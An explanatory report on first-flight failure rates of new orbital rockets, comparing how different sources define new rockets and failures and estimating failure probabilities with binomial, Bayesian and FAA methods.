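# How often new rockets fail on their first flight, and what that implies for other new technologies

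## What counts as a new rocket, a first flight and a failure

An orbital launch vehicle is a rocket that puts satellites, capsules or people into orbit around the Earth. New models often fail on their first flight, meaning the first attempt to reach orbit with a given design. Published failure rates for first flights range from about one in ten to about three in four. Part of that spread reflects real differences between the organisations that build rockets, and much of the rest comes from differences in which rockets are counted as new and which outcomes are counted as failures. Regulators use the record of first flights to protect people on the ground, and writers on other new technologies, including advanced AI, have used it as a guide to how first attempts go.

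### How an orbital launch proceeds

Nearly all orbital rockets consist of stages, each with its own engines and propellant. Dropping an empty stage on the way up leaves less mass for the next one to push. *Ariane 6* (2024), a post-launch update from the European Space Agency, gives a timeline for the first flight of one such rocket, Europe's Ariane 6, on 9 July 2024. The main engine ignited on the pad, the solid-fuel boosters at its sides lit, and the rocket lifted off. The boosters separated after 137 seconds and the main stage about five minutes later. The upper stage then lit its own engine and entered an elliptical orbit of 300 by 600 kilometres. The fairing, the shell that shields the payload from the air, had fallen away during the climb. After coasting for 35 minutes, the upper stage fired again to make its orbit circular at 580 kilometres, then released eight satellites.

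Most of these steps can begin only if the earlier ones have worked, so even modest risks add up. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, gives an example in its 2011 handbook on flight safety analysis. Each stage of a three-stage rocket has a 10% chance of failing if the stage before it has worked. The chance that all three work is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, so the rocket has about a 27% chance of failing.

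The sequence also limits what engineers can try beforehand. A test pilot can taxi a new aircraft, lift it off the runway, land, inspect it and go a little faster the next day. An expendable rocket cannot be flown in such gradual steps. Once it leaves the pad, it either reaches orbit or comes down, and engineers cannot recover the stages to inspect them. They can fire engines and whole stages on test stands, but a stand cannot reproduce the whole flight, with its changing loads, separations at altitude and engine starts in near-vacuum. ESA says it could not test on the ground how the upper stage would behave in weightlessness. Before the first flight of its New Glenn rocket, Blue Origin (2025) likewise said that no amount of ground testing or simulation could replace flying it.

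Rockets also have little strength to spare. Propellant makes up most of the weight at liftoff, and every extra kilogram of structure in the upper stage means a kilogram less payload, so designers make the structure only slightly stronger than the expected loads require. *Our rockets always blow up*, by the space historian Dwayne Day (2006), notes that an aeroplane can glide after an engine fails and that B-17 bombers flew home from Germany full of holes, whereas structural failure destroys a rocket. Day also says that a rocket crashes if it loses an engine, but this isn't always true of rockets with many engines. A Falcon 9 lost one of its nine engines in October 2012 and still delivered its main cargo.

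### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of past cases in which an outcome occurred, used as a starting estimate for the next case. Those past cases are the reference class. Suppose that 20 new rockets have flown and 8 failed on their first flight, giving a base rate of 40%. Five of the 20 came from new entrants, organisations that had never before launched a rocket to orbit successfully, and 4 of those 5 failed. Someone estimating the chance that a new entrant's next rocket will fail on its first flight could justify either 40%, using all new rockets, or 80%, using only new entrants' rockets. The narrower class is more similar to the case being estimated, but it contains only five flights, so one different outcome would change the figure by 20 percentage points.

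American launch rules specify a reference class for new vehicles. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the estimated probability of failure must account for all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". The FAA released draft guidance on this rule, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, for comment in August 2025 (FAA, 2025). Under the draft, similarity depends on the vehicle, the organisation behind it and the developer's approach to reliability. An operator may give each past flight a weight between 0 and 1 according to how closely it matches. This allows partly similar flights to count in part, but choosing the weights still requires judgement.

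### New designs, derivatives and variants

The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) acknowledges in a note that there is no formal definition of a new launch vehicle. Nearly every new rocket uses some heritage hardware, meaning engines, stages or electronics that have already flown on another rocket. *First flight facts*, a 2006 article in The Space Review, traces the first-stage engine of the Delta 2, then still in service, back to Vanguard in the 1950s. It describes a spectrum of newness and, as a working rule, counts a rocket as new if it does not derive directly from an existing one, even if the two share components.

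Rockets made from missiles are hard to classify under that rule. Day counted first orbital attempts by rocket family and found 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures. The successes include Start-1, Rockot, Shtil and Minotaur, all built largely out of ballistic missiles. Without those four, there are 21 successes, equal to the number of failures. But it would then be hard to justify keeping the rocket that launched Sputnik, which Day also counts as a success, because it too had flown first as a missile.

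Upgrades are even harder to classify, because rockets in service are often modified. In its 2011 handbook, the FAA counted a modified rocket as new if its performance had more than doubled. The handbook also shows that performance gains are only loosely related to the amount of redesign. The H-2A, a fairly complex modification of Japan's H-2, gained only 4%, while the EC-A version of Europe's Ariane 5 gained 56%. Neither appears in the handbook's table of new rockets. The EC-A failed on its first flight in December 2002, so the doubling rule leaves a failure out of the count.

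The same handbook counts the Delta IV Heavy as a new rocket, separate from the Delta IV Medium, partly because the larger version seemed to need its own demonstration flight. That flight, in 2004, left its main payload in a poor orbit. Day's count by family has no entry for the Heavy and lists the Delta 4 once, as a success.

The 2025 draft replaces the doubling rule with judgement. It gives Falcon 1, Falcon 9 v1.0 and Falcon 9 v1.1 as examples of upgrades large enough to make earlier flights less relevant or irrelevant. A redesigned joint, a refined guidance program or a repair after an accident normally does not make a rocket new. A rocket counts as new if its stages have never flown together, even if the same company has already flown each of them.

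The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell, who keeps one of the most widely used public launch records, uses a simpler criterion. On Jonathan's Space Pages, he starts a new rocket family whenever the tank diameter changes. He acknowledges that this is in some ways superficial, since engineers care more about engines and avionics, but it is easy to apply and groups some 1,500 variants into about 330 families.

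Slingshot Aerospace, the company behind the commercial launch database Seradata, counts more variants as separate rockets. Its *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* lists Vega-C separately from Vega, and Angara A5 separately from Angara 1.2, in a table of first flights since 2010. The table records all four first flights as successes, so merging each pair would remove two successes and change the total from 18 failures in 40 to 18 in 38. Counting variants separately makes the record look slightly better here, but it made the record look worse with the Delta IV Heavy, so readers have no standard correction to apply to someone else's count.

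### Lost rockets, lost missions and hazards to the public

A mission failure is a flight that does not deliver its payload to a usable orbit, whether or not the rocket survives. The Space Review put the worldwide rate of mission failure from 1980 to 2006 at about 6% of launches. In about half of those failures the rocket reached the wrong orbit, so counting only rockets that never reached orbit would have given a rate of about 3%.

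The FAA defines failure differently because its job is to protect people under the flight path. Under the current rule, a flight counts as a failure if the vehicle leaves any planned phase unfinished. It also counts as one if an anomaly shows that a stage or its debris could come down outside the normal range of trajectories, on that mission or a similar future one. The 2025 draft states that this is "not synonymous with a mission failure", and either can happen without the other. For example, a rocket may deliver its satellite but drop debris where nobody planned for it, or the satellite may not work when it reaches orbit even though every piece of the rocket went where it should.

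The 2005 guide also defines the start of a flight as liftoff, meaning any motion relative to the launch platform. An explosion on the pad before liftoff therefore doesn't count in the rocket's flight history, but an accidental liftoff does.

The measured failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The FAA's handbook has data on experienced developers, defined as those with at least one earlier rocket that had reached orbit and shown a failure probability of no more than 33%. Of 24 first flights by such developers between 1980 and 2008, seven ended early, a rate of 29%, and four more continued with degraded performance. The FAA advised counting a degraded flight as a failure unless clear evidence showed that a repeat could not endanger the public. Counting all four as failures raises the rate to 11 in 24, or 46%.

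McDowell's *Launch Success Fractions* scores each launch from 0 to 1, because McDowell considers a pass-or-fail verdict crude. A single payload in a usable but imperfect orbit earns 0.75, one in an unusable orbit earns 0.40, and a launch that never reaches orbit earns 0. If a flight carries main and secondary payloads, the main ones count roughly three times as much toward the score. The Falcon 9 that lost an engine in 2012 scored 0.85, because its main cargo arrived perfectly and a small satellite did not. The first Delta IV Heavy scored 0.45. When a pass-or-fail verdict is needed, McDowell counts any score below 0.75 as a failure, but adds that one could argue for a slightly lower threshold.

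### Ariane 6, New Glenn and Starship

Ariane 6 fell almost exactly on that line. After it had released its eight satellites, the upper stage was to fire a third time, steer itself back into the atmosphere and burn up. A small auxiliary power and propulsion unit shut down early, so the third burn never happened. Two re-entry capsules stayed on board, since releasing them would have added to the debris in orbit. ESA called the flight a great success for Europe. Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* (2025) calls it a partial failure, yet includes it among the year's eight failures, and Seradata's table of first flights has it simply as a failure. (The same article has the capsules deployed at the wrong altitudes. ESA's account, that they never left the rocket, is the better one, and Spaceflight Now's *European Space Agency launches inaugural Ariane 6 rocket,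 encounters upper stage issue* agrees with it.)

On McDowell's scale, a secondary payload that fails to separate lowers a launch's score to 0.75, the lowest passing score. "Mostly successful" seems the fairest description of this launch, because the satellites reached their planned orbit. The FAA's test is harsher on it, because a planned phase did not happen and a stage that should have come down under control stayed in orbit.

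Counts of failed launches for the whole year differ for a similar reason. Seradata's eight failures are launches that missed their correct orbits. McDowell's figures, reported in Aviation Week's *Space Ops*, show only five launches that failed to reach orbit at all. Ariane 6 is one of the three additional failures in Seradata's count.

New Glenn, Blue Origin's large rocket, first flew on 16 January 2025. It reached orbit 13 minutes after liftoff, according to ABC News' *Jeff Bezos’ Blue Origin launches massive New Glenn rocket*, with a test payload that was meant to stay attached to the second stage. The first-stage booster, which Blue Origin had hoped to land on a vessel in the Atlantic, was lost on the way down. Ten days before the launch, the company had named reaching orbit as its key objective and called the landing ambitious, so it did not redefine success after losing the booster.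 Seradata's table counts the flight as a success, which is correct when success means delivery to orbit.

The lost booster nevertheless led to an FAA mishap investigation, which the agency had closed by the end of March, as Via Satellite (2025) reported. The 2025 draft guidance counts the unplanned permanent loss of a launch vehicle as a failure and treats a reusable booster's landing burn as a separate event. New Glenn's debut would presumably count as a successful ascent and a failed landing. On its third flight, in April 2026, the booster landed on its barge but the satellite ended up in the wrong orbit, according to DW. The FAA ordered an investigation that time too, although the two flights had very different results for a customer.

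Starship's first flight may not belong in the count at all. On 20 April 2023 SpaceX launched the complete vehicle, a Starship upper stage on a Super Heavy booster, for the first time. According to Spaceflight Now's *Starship • Integrated Flight Test*, the plan was to approach orbital velocity, travel nearly once around the Earth and come down near Hawaii. The flight lasted four minutes. Several engines went out during the climb, and the vehicle peaked at about 39 kilometres, lost altitude and began to tumble. SpaceX said in a statement quoted by CBS News that the flight termination system was commanded on both stages.

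The Starship test flight was a failure by the FAA's definition because the rocket did not complete its planned flight. SpaceX said that success in such a test "comes from what we learn", and The Planetary Society took much the same view in its headline, *SpaceX's Starship test flight succeeds despite not reaching orbit*. SpaceX may well have got what it wanted from the flight.

Seradata's table leaves out Starship. Slingshot Aerospace excluded the four Starship flights of 2024 from that year's total because they were suborbital, and The Space Review's *The year new launch vehicles finally lift off* left out the two flights of 2023 for the same reason. McDowell's total for 2024 includes that year's four as near-orbital. Strictly, the exclusion is correct, since a flight that is not meant to complete an orbit is not an attempt to reach one. But it favours developers who test this way. A company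 can fly complete rockets just short of orbit several times, lose some of them, fix what broke, and only then attempt the orbital flight that the table will count as its first.

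## Counts of first flights since 1957

### Rocket families from Sputnik to 2006

Using McDowell's launch records, Day counted 48 rocket families that had made a first orbital attempt since Sputnik in 1957, and 21 of them failed on that attempt. That is a failure rate of 44%, or 48% if the two partial successes (the Soviet R-36O and Energiya) count as failures too. Day made the count after SpaceX lost its first rocket, Falcon 1, on 24 March 2006, and many people remarked that most new rockets blow up or crash the first time. Both rates are a little under half, so the remark was slightly wrong. Day left Falcon 1 off the list, and adding it gives 22 failures in 49.

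Day's rule was to count Thor Able, for instance, but not Thor Agena or Delta, which used the same first stage. The list doesn't always follow this rule, since it counts both the American Scout, as a failure, and a later version, Scout D, as a success.

Hill (2006), in *First flight success isn't the whole story*, objected a week later that Day had mixed rockets built from scratch with rockets that had already flown as missiles. Day's list counts the Atlas B as a success, but it was an improved version of the Atlas A missile, which did not fly successfully until its third attempt. The Jupiter C, which launched the first successful American satellite, was developed from the Redstone missile, whose early failures had already happened in its own test programme. Hill traced nine of Day's 25 successes to earlier missiles or rockets.

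The objection is sound, but Hill applied it only to the successes. Some of the rockets that failed were also based on missiles. Thor Able used the Thor missile as its first stage, and Kosmos 11K63 used the Soviet R-12. Removing only Hill's nine successes would therefore bias the count, raising the failure rate to 21 in 39, or 54%. Basing a rocket on a missile probably helps, as Hill says, but how much cannot be determined from Day's list.

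The failure rate on Day's list hardly changes with time. Of the 26 families that first flew before 1980, 12 failed on their first flight (46%), as did 9 of the 22 that came later (41%). The Space Review's different objection, that the early decades are a poor guide to modern rockets because almost nobody then knew how to build one, seems reasonable but gets little support from these counts. Hill's point may partly explain why the rate fell so little, since many of the early rockets had already been tested as missiles, whereas several of the later ones came from countries or companies trying to reach orbit for the first time.

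### New entrants and experienced developers, 1980 to 2002

The Space Review counted 29 new rockets that made their first flights between January 1980 and the end of March 2002. Fourteen of those flights ended in mission failure. That is 48%, eight times the rate for all launches since 1980. Experienced companies failed on 33% of their first flights and inexperienced ones on 73%.

The FAA's 2005 guide gives the counts for what looks like the same set of rockets. Between 1980 and 2002, developers that had never launched successfully failed in 8 of 11 first flights, and experienced developers failed in 5 of 18. The Space Review's percentages correspond to 8 of 11 and 6 of 18, so the two sources differ by one failure among experienced developers. Neither identifies the flight. The difference may be due to the FAA's definition of failure, which concerns hazards to the public.

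These samples are so small that reclassifying one launch changes whether the gap is statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. If experience had no effect, a gap at least as large as the FAA's would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and one at least as large as The Space Review's about 6% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions in small samples). The two counts are also not independent confirmation of each other.

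The results also depend on which rockets are counted. Day's list has only 19 rockets for the same period, eight of them failures. Under The Space Review's rule, the count includes ten more rockets and six more failures. The FAA guide warned that there are so few new rockets that sorting them by design, development process, team experience and country might be impractical. When its successor, the 2011 handbook, extended the count for experienced developers to 2008, the rate rose only from 28% to 29%.

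The FAA's 2025 draft guidance suggests that new entrants do much worse partly because their safety programmes are immature and partly because their methods differ. Developers who follow a "fail fast, fail forward" approach generally fail more often on early flights than those who try to remove weaknesses before launch, as US government programmes traditionally have. Some new entrants choose the first approach because a lost rocket costs them less than years of extra analysis. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how much failure developers were willing to accept, and the counts cannot be used to separate this from inexperience.

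### Seradata's claim of improvement

Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (October 2013) concluded, after a run of successful debuts, that first flights were becoming more reliable. Its table of "brand new" rockets listed 11 failures in 22 first flights since 1990, but only 3 in 10 since 2000, which implies 8 in 12 during the 1990s.

This was weak evidence even at the time. If the underlying failure rate had not changed between the two periods, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The rockets were also loosely selected. Three of the ten since 2000 were modified versions of earlier rockets (Ariane 5GS, Ariane 5ECA and Atlas 3A), and the table omitted China's KT-1, which failed in 2002 and appears on Day's list. Adding KT-1 brings the count since 2000 to 4 failures in 11 first flights.

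Later first flights did not support Seradata's view that the failure rate was falling. The 2025 table from Slingshot Aerospace gives a total of 18 failures in 40 first flights since 2010, or 45%, but it lists only 39 rockets, which makes the rate 46%. Four of them (Falcon 9, Vega, Antares and Epsilon) had flown before the 2013 article, and all four succeeded. Of the 35 that flew afterwards, 18 failed. That is 51%, about the same as the rate for the whole period since 1990.

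The 2025 table has other errors. It dates Spectrum's first flight to January 2025, although the accompanying article correctly gives 30 March, and it dates Angara 1.2's to 2014, although that rocket first flew to orbit in 2022. These errors don't affect the total, but omissions could. The table leaves out at least seven Chinese rockets that first flew between 2019 and 2022. Hyperbola-1, Ceres-1, Kinetica-1, Long March 8 and Long March 6A reached orbit on their first flights, while OS-M and Kuaizhou-11 did not. Including them would give 20 failures in 46 first flights, or 43%.

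### New rockets since April 2025

Spectrum is the last rocket in Slingshot Aerospace's table. Twelve more rockets made their first orbital attempt between Spectrum's first launch and 5 December 2026, and four of them failed.

| Rocket | Developer | First orbital attempt | Outcome | Developer's earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eris | Gilmour Space, Australia | 30 July 2025 | Failure | New entrant |
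| Zhuque-3 | LandSpace, China | 3 December 2025 | Success | Had reached orbit |
| Hanbit-Nano | Innospace, South Korea | 23 December 2025 | Failure | New entrant |
| Long March 12A | Shanghai Academy of Spaceflight Technology, China | 23 December 2025 | Success | Had reached orbit |
| Ceres-2 | Galactic Energy, China | 17 January 2026 | Failure | Had reached orbit |
| Kinetica 2 | CAS Space, China | 30 March 2026 | Success | Had reached orbit |
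| Tianlong-3 | Space Pioneer, China | 3 April 2026 | Failure | Had reached orbit |
| Long March 12B | CASC, China | 1 June 2026 | Success | Had reached orbit |
| Long March 10B | China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology | 10 July 2026 | Success | Had reached orbit |
| Vikram-1 | Skyroot Aerospace, India | 18 July 2026 | Success | New entrant |
| Pallas-1 | Galactic Energy, China | 1 September 2026 | Success | Had reached orbit |
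| Starship | SpaceX, United States | September 2026 | Success | Had reached orbit |

Some of these entries are debatable. Starship reached orbit on its fourteenth flight. The first 13 stopped short of orbit, and several ended in the loss of the vehicle. Because only orbital attempts count here, Starship counts as a first-flight success. Long March 12A and 12B share a name with the Long March 12 of 2024, and a stricter count might treat them as versions of it. Without those two, there are 4 failures in 10.

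Two other launches are missing from the table. Russia's Soyuz-5 had a successful first flight on 30 April 2026, but tallies of the year's orbital launches leave it out. Iran launched and lost a Zuljanah rocket in September 2025, and it is unclear whether that flight was meant to reach orbit.

Counting variants as new rockets would change the result much more. At least nine modified versions of existing rockets also made their first flights in these 20 months, including the four-booster Ariane 6 and three versions of Japan's H3. Only one failed, a new version of the Vulcan rocket that was lost with 40 satellites on board on 15 November 2026. It was the first outright failure for its maker, United Launch Alliance, according to CBS News' *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites* (2026). Including the nine variants lowers the failure rate from 33% to 24%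 (5 in 21). NASA's figure of 15 failures in 151 flights is lower still, at about 10%.

Adding the twelve rockets to Slingshot Aerospace's 39 gives 22 failures in 51 first flights since 2010, or 43%. The 95% interval, calculated by Wilson's method, is 31% to 57%. This is the range of underlying failure rates that would fit this count reasonably well if every flight had the same chance of failing. The chances plainly differed, so the interval describes only the uncertainty from the small number of flights. Counting Starship from its first launch in April 2023 would turn one success into a failure and raise the rate to 45%.

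Very different failures count the same in all of these figures. *Small Launchers* (Kulu, 2025), a survey of the small-rocket industry, notes that Rocket Lab's Electron nearly reached orbit on its first attempt in 2017. Spectrum flew for about 30 seconds, and Eris lost thrust after 14 seconds.

For comparison, *Satellite statistics* from Jonathan's Space Pages had recorded 403 failures in 7,390 attempts to reach orbit (5.5%) before the end of 2026. That measure is slightly more lenient than the first-flight counts because it doesn't count reaching the wrong orbit as a failure. The contrast is larger within 2026, when two of the eight new rockets failed on their first flights, compared with six of the other 278 orbital launches up to 5 December (about 2%).

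### Change over time

The main counts compare as follows.

| Count | Period | Which rockets | First flights | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1957 to March 2006 | One per rocket family | 48 | 21 | 44% |
| The Space Review | 1980 to March 2002 | Not derived directly from an existing rocket | 29 | 14 | 48% |
| FAA guide, new entrants | 1980 to 2002 | Developer had no earlier successful launch | 11 | 8 | 73% |
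| FAA guide, experienced | 1980 to 2002 | Developer had an earlier rocket with a failure probability of 33% or less | 18 | 5 | 28% |
| Seradata | 1990 to October 2013 | "Brand new", with some modified versions | 22 | 11 | 50% |
| Slingshot Aerospace | 2010 to March 2025 | New rockets, with some variants listed separately | 39 | 18 | 46% |
| The same list, extended | 2010 to 5 December 2026 | As above, plus the twelve newer rockets | 51 | 22 | 43% |

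Apart from the FAA's two subgroups, every rate lies between 43% and 50%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the counts were independent, because they share many rockets. For example, Ariane 5 and Delta 3 are failures on both Day's list and Seradata's. But the rate was 46% for rockets that first flew before 1980 and 43% for those that first flew since 2010, and these two groups do not overlap.

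The first-flight failure rate on the extended list has varied since 2010. None of the five new rockets of 2010 to 2014 failed, compared with 4 of 10 in 2015 to 2019, 14 of 24 between 2020 and March 2025, and 4 of the latest 12. The rise coincided with the arrival of many new companies. The five rockets of 2010 to 2014 all came from established organisations, including SpaceX, which had already reached orbit with Falcon 1. Between 2020 and March 2025, 12 of the 24 came from new entrants, and 8 of those 12 failed.

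The latest drop, from 18 failures in 39 first flights to 4 in 12, is weak evidence of improvement, which is how Seradata interpreted an earlier drop in 2013. If the underlying failure rate had not changed since 2010, a difference at least this large would appear about half the time. The interval for the latest twelve flights alone runs from 14% to 61%. The mix of developers has also shifted again, with only three of the twelve rockets coming from new entrants, and two of those failed.

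If the true first-flight failure rate fell from 45% to 30%, an analyst would need about 160 first flights from before the change and 160 from after it to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. About seven new rockets a year have appeared recently, so the second group alone would take more than two decades to collect. The available counts can rule out a drop to the failure rate of mature rockets, but a moderate improvement could easily go undetected.

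### Experience, size and country since 2010

New entrants still fail more often on first flights than experienced developers do. On the extended list, new entrants failed in 13 of 18 first flights (72%), and experienced developers, meaning those that had already put a rocket into orbit, failed in 9 of 33 (27%). The FAA found almost the same rates for 1980 to 2002 in a completely different set of rockets. The 95% intervals for the extended list, 49% to 88% and 15% to 44%, do not overlap. If experience made no difference, a gap this large would arise about three times in a thousand.

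Some of the classifications are disputable. By the FAA's stricter test, SpaceX was not yet experienced when it first launched Falcon 9 in 2010, because Falcon 1 had failed in three of its five flights. South Korea's space agency had reached orbit before it built the KSLV-II, but on a rocket with a Russian first stage. Reclassifying either rocket changes the failure rates by only a few percentage points. The seven missing Chinese rockets matter more, because four came from new entrants and three of those succeeded. Adding all seven lowers the new entrants' failure rate to 14 in 22 (64%) and leaves the experienced developers' at 10 in 36 (28%). The gap is still wide, but the figure of about 73% for new entrants is probably partly due to which rockets the compilers noticed.

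Size seems to matter about as much as experience. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which estimates the reliability of upcoming US national security launches, reported that 7 of 11 small launchers had succeeded on their first flight, a failure rate of 36%. Its records cover American and European rockets. It also found that medium-sized rockets had been more reliable than small or heavy ones across all flights, not just first flights.

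Kulu defines a small launcher as one that can carry up to 1,500 kg to a sun-synchronous orbit (a near-polar orbit popular for observing the Earth) at 700 kilometres. By their published capacities, 27 of the 51 rockets are small. Of these, 18 failed on their first flight (67%), compared with 4 of the 24 larger rockets (17%). A few rockets, such as the KSLV-II and Zhuque-2, are close to the limit, but putting them in the other group changes the failure rates only slightly.

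Most new entrants begin with small rockets, so the effects of size and experience are hard to separate. Dividing the 51 flights by both gives the following:

| Developer | Small rockets: failures | Larger rockets: failures |
|---|---|---|
| New entrant | 12 of 15 | 1 of 3 |
| Experienced | 6 of 12 | 3 of 21 |

Experienced developers failed in half of their first flights with small rockets but in only one in seven with larger ones, so experience alone does not explain the gap. Larger rockets also tend to have larger budgets, longer test programmes and more expensive payloads, and these may matter more than size itself. The table cannot show whether a new entrant would do better by starting with a larger rocket, because only three have tried since 2010. Blue Origin succeeded with New Glenn and China's Orienspace with Gravity-1, while LandSpace failed with Zhuque-2.

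Failure rates also differ widely between countries. Chinese rockets failed in 4 of 19 first flights (21%), American rockets in 7 of 13 (54%) and those of all other countries in 11 of 19 (58%). In the United States, new entrants failed in 7 of 8 first flights, while established organisations succeeded in all 5. In China, all ten rockets from the state-owned launch industry (eight Long March models and two called Jielong) reached orbit on the first attempt, and all four failures came from commercial companies.

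Experience seems to have helped less outside the United States and China, where established organisations failed in 7 of 13 first flights. The failures include Europe's Ariane 6, Japan's H3 and India's SSLV, though Ariane 6 counts as one only because Seradata scored it that way. The group also includes the North Korean and Iranian programmes, so its average failure rate describes none of its members well. When the flights are divided this finely, most countries have between one and four, so a single launch can change a national rate by 25 percentage points or more.

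The counts also leave out rockets that never launched, including those whose developers ran out of money or found a fatal flaw on the test stand. Kulu's database had 216 small launchers in August 2025, and 111 of them were cancelled, dormant or still only concepts. The new entrants' failure rate of roughly 70% therefore applies only to companies that attempted a launch. A newly founded rocket company's chance of reaching orbit on its first attempt is lower than roughly 30%, because many such companies never make an attempt.

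## Estimating the chance that the next new rocket fails

The simplest estimates for the next first flight are the FAA's failure rates for 1980 to 2002, which were 73% for new entrants (8 of 11) and 28% for experienced developers (5 of 18). These percentages don't reflect how few flights they are based on, and the same method doesn't work for very short records. It would give a rocket that succeeded on its only flight a 0% chance of failing on its second. Bayesian statistics avoids this by combining the count with a starting assumption about the failure rate.

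### The binomial model

The binomial model assumes that every first flight has the same unknown probability of failure, p, and that no result affects any other. The chance of exactly 8 failures in 11 flights is then 165 × p⁸ × (1 − p)³, where 165 is the number of ways to choose which eight flights fail. This chance is highest, at 26%, when p equals the observed rate of 0.73. But it is still 8% when p is 0.5 and 7% when p is 0.9, so the count does not rule out either value.

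Rockets don't all have the same p. *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging*, a case study of the Centaur upper stage, argues that even tens of launches of one vehicle are rarely samples from a single distribution, because engineers keep changing the design. First flights by different companies surely vary more. This variation does little harm to a first-flight estimate, because someone who knows only that the next rocket comes from a new entrant needs the average for new entrants, which the count measures.

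### The Bayesian update

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p is before looking at the flights. The usual prior for counts of failures and successes is a beta distribution, in which the plausibility of each value is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The numbers a and b act like counts of failures and successes already observed. Setting both to 1 gives the uniform prior, under which every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

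The next step is to multiply the prior by the probability of the observed results, which is pʳ × (1 − p)ˢ for a record of r failures and s successes. The product is another beta distribution, with a + r in place of a and b + s in place of b. The estimated chance that the next flight fails is the mean of this distribution, (a + r) / (a + b + r + s).

For new entrants, a rises from 1 to 9 and b from 1 to 4, which gives an estimated chance of failure of 9/13, or 69%. For experienced developers, a rises to 6 and b to 14, which gives 6/20, or 30%. Under these distributions, there is a 95% probability that the new entrants' underlying failure rate is between 43% and 90%, and a 95% probability that the experienced developers' rate is between 13% and 51%.

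Both estimates are slightly closer to 50% than the observed rates are. Yoo and Kim (2020) show in *A Study on the Estimation of Launch Success Probability* that the updated mean always lies between the prior's mean and the observed rate. For new entrants, the prior's 50% has a weight of 2/13 and the observed 73% has a weight of 11/13. The prior's weight shrinks as flights accumulate.

New results update the estimate in the same way, with the old answer as the new prior. Adding the extended list's results since 2010 (13 failures in 18 for new entrants, 9 in 33 for experienced developers) gives a failure probability of 22/31 (71%) for a new entrant and 15/53 (28%) for an experienced developer. The 95% intervals narrow to 54–85% for a new entrant and 17–41% for an experienced developer.

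The choice of prior hardly matters here, although one can object to a uniform prior because nobody really considers a 99% failure rate as plausible as a 30% one. The main alternative, the Jeffreys prior, sets a and b to 0.5 and so gives the prior half as much weight. With the 1980 to 2002 counts, it produces estimates of 71% and 29% for the two groups of developers, within two percentage points of the uniform prior's results. The choice of group matters far more, changing the estimate by about 40 points.

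### Priors taken from launch records

Seth Guikema and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell applied Bayesian methods to rockets in a 2004 article in the *Journal of Spacecraft and Rockets*, which the FAA cited a year later as an example of a potentially valid approach. Yoo and Kim describe the method as starting from a uniform beta distribution and updating it twice with launch records. Applied to past rockets, the method gives a distribution for the success rate of a rocket that has never flown. Yoo and Kim object that it cannot reflect a particular rocket's own reliability or its similarity to certain other models. A space agency's tenth rocket and a start-up's first would therefore begin with the same estimate.

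Guikema and Paté-Cornell (2005), in *Probability of infancy problems for space launch vehicles*, looked at the first five launches of each vehicle and found mean failure rates of about one in three on first flights and one in four on second flights. Yoo and Kim divided all orbital launches from 1957 to 2019 into rocket families and found an even lower first-flight failure rate of 28% (67 of 240). Day found only 48 new families up to 2006, so Yoo and Kim's much longer list probably includes many derivatives of proven rockets. Their 28% is a reasonable starting point for a modified rocket, but too low for a new design from a new company.

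A prior can also be too optimistic if it is based on all of a rocket family's flights, because later flights fail less often than the first. Yoo and Kim built a prior from the overall success rates of the 240 families. Its mean implies a 19% chance of failure, but 28% of first flights in the same data failed.

Yoo and Kim nevertheless found that this prior performed best of the six they compared. Its estimates typically differed from each family's observed success rate by 9.2 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for the Jeffreys prior and 14.7 for the uniform one. This is a poor test of forecasting. A prior with little weight will nearly always do well, because its estimates closely follow the same record they are compared with. Yoo and Kim attribute the result to the low weight of the best priors. A first flight has no record to follow, so the estimate depends only on the prior's mean.

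Australia's flight safety code estimates a rocket's chance of failure with a formula that includes a prior. Yoo and Kim show that, for an expendable rocket, this prior is equivalent to starting with one failure and three successes. The estimated chance of failure is therefore 25% before the first flight, and it rises to 40% if that flight fails or falls to 20% if it succeeds. The estimate does not depend on who built the rocket.

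### The FAA's methods from 2000 to 2005

The FAA's first proposal, in October 2000, was even simpler. It would have assigned every launch vehicle a failure probability of 0.31 for its first 15 flights and 0.10 for the next 15, after which the operator would use the vehicle's own failure rate. A rocket that had never failed would still have had an assumed 31% chance of failing on its 15th flight, whereas a uniform prior updated with 14 successes gives 1/16, or 6%. The proposal also did not distinguish between new and experienced developers.

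The FAA's 2005 guide, which called the earlier method rigid, estimates the failure probability for a rocket's first two flights from the record of similar vehicles. It uses the upper limit of a 60% two-sided confidence interval, which is the failure probability at which a record at least as good as the observed one would occur only 20% of the time. The exact binomial calculation gives a limit of 0.86 for 8 failures in 11 flights and 0.40 for 5 in 18.

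The gap between these figures and the observed rates of 0.73 and 0.28 shrinks as the amount of data grows. If new entrants had failed on 80 of 110 first flights, the observed rate would still be 0.73, but the upper limit would be only about 0.77. The FAA can also adjust the estimate for the operator's experience and other factors, and it may accept expert opinion or a Bayesian calculation instead.

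After two flights, the guide switches to the vehicle's own record and a table of reference values. Each reference value is the midpoint of the 60% interval, or half the upper limit if there have been no failures. The last column shows a Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior, which the FAA also accepts.

| Record so far | Lower limit | Reference value | Upper limit | With a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
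| 0 failures in 2 flights | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 1 failure in 2 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 2 failures in 2 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0 failures in 8 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 2 failures in 8 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

An operator can depart from the reference value for good reason, but only within the limits. For example, a failure that exposed poor quality control might count more than one with another cause, and a proven repair might lower the estimate.

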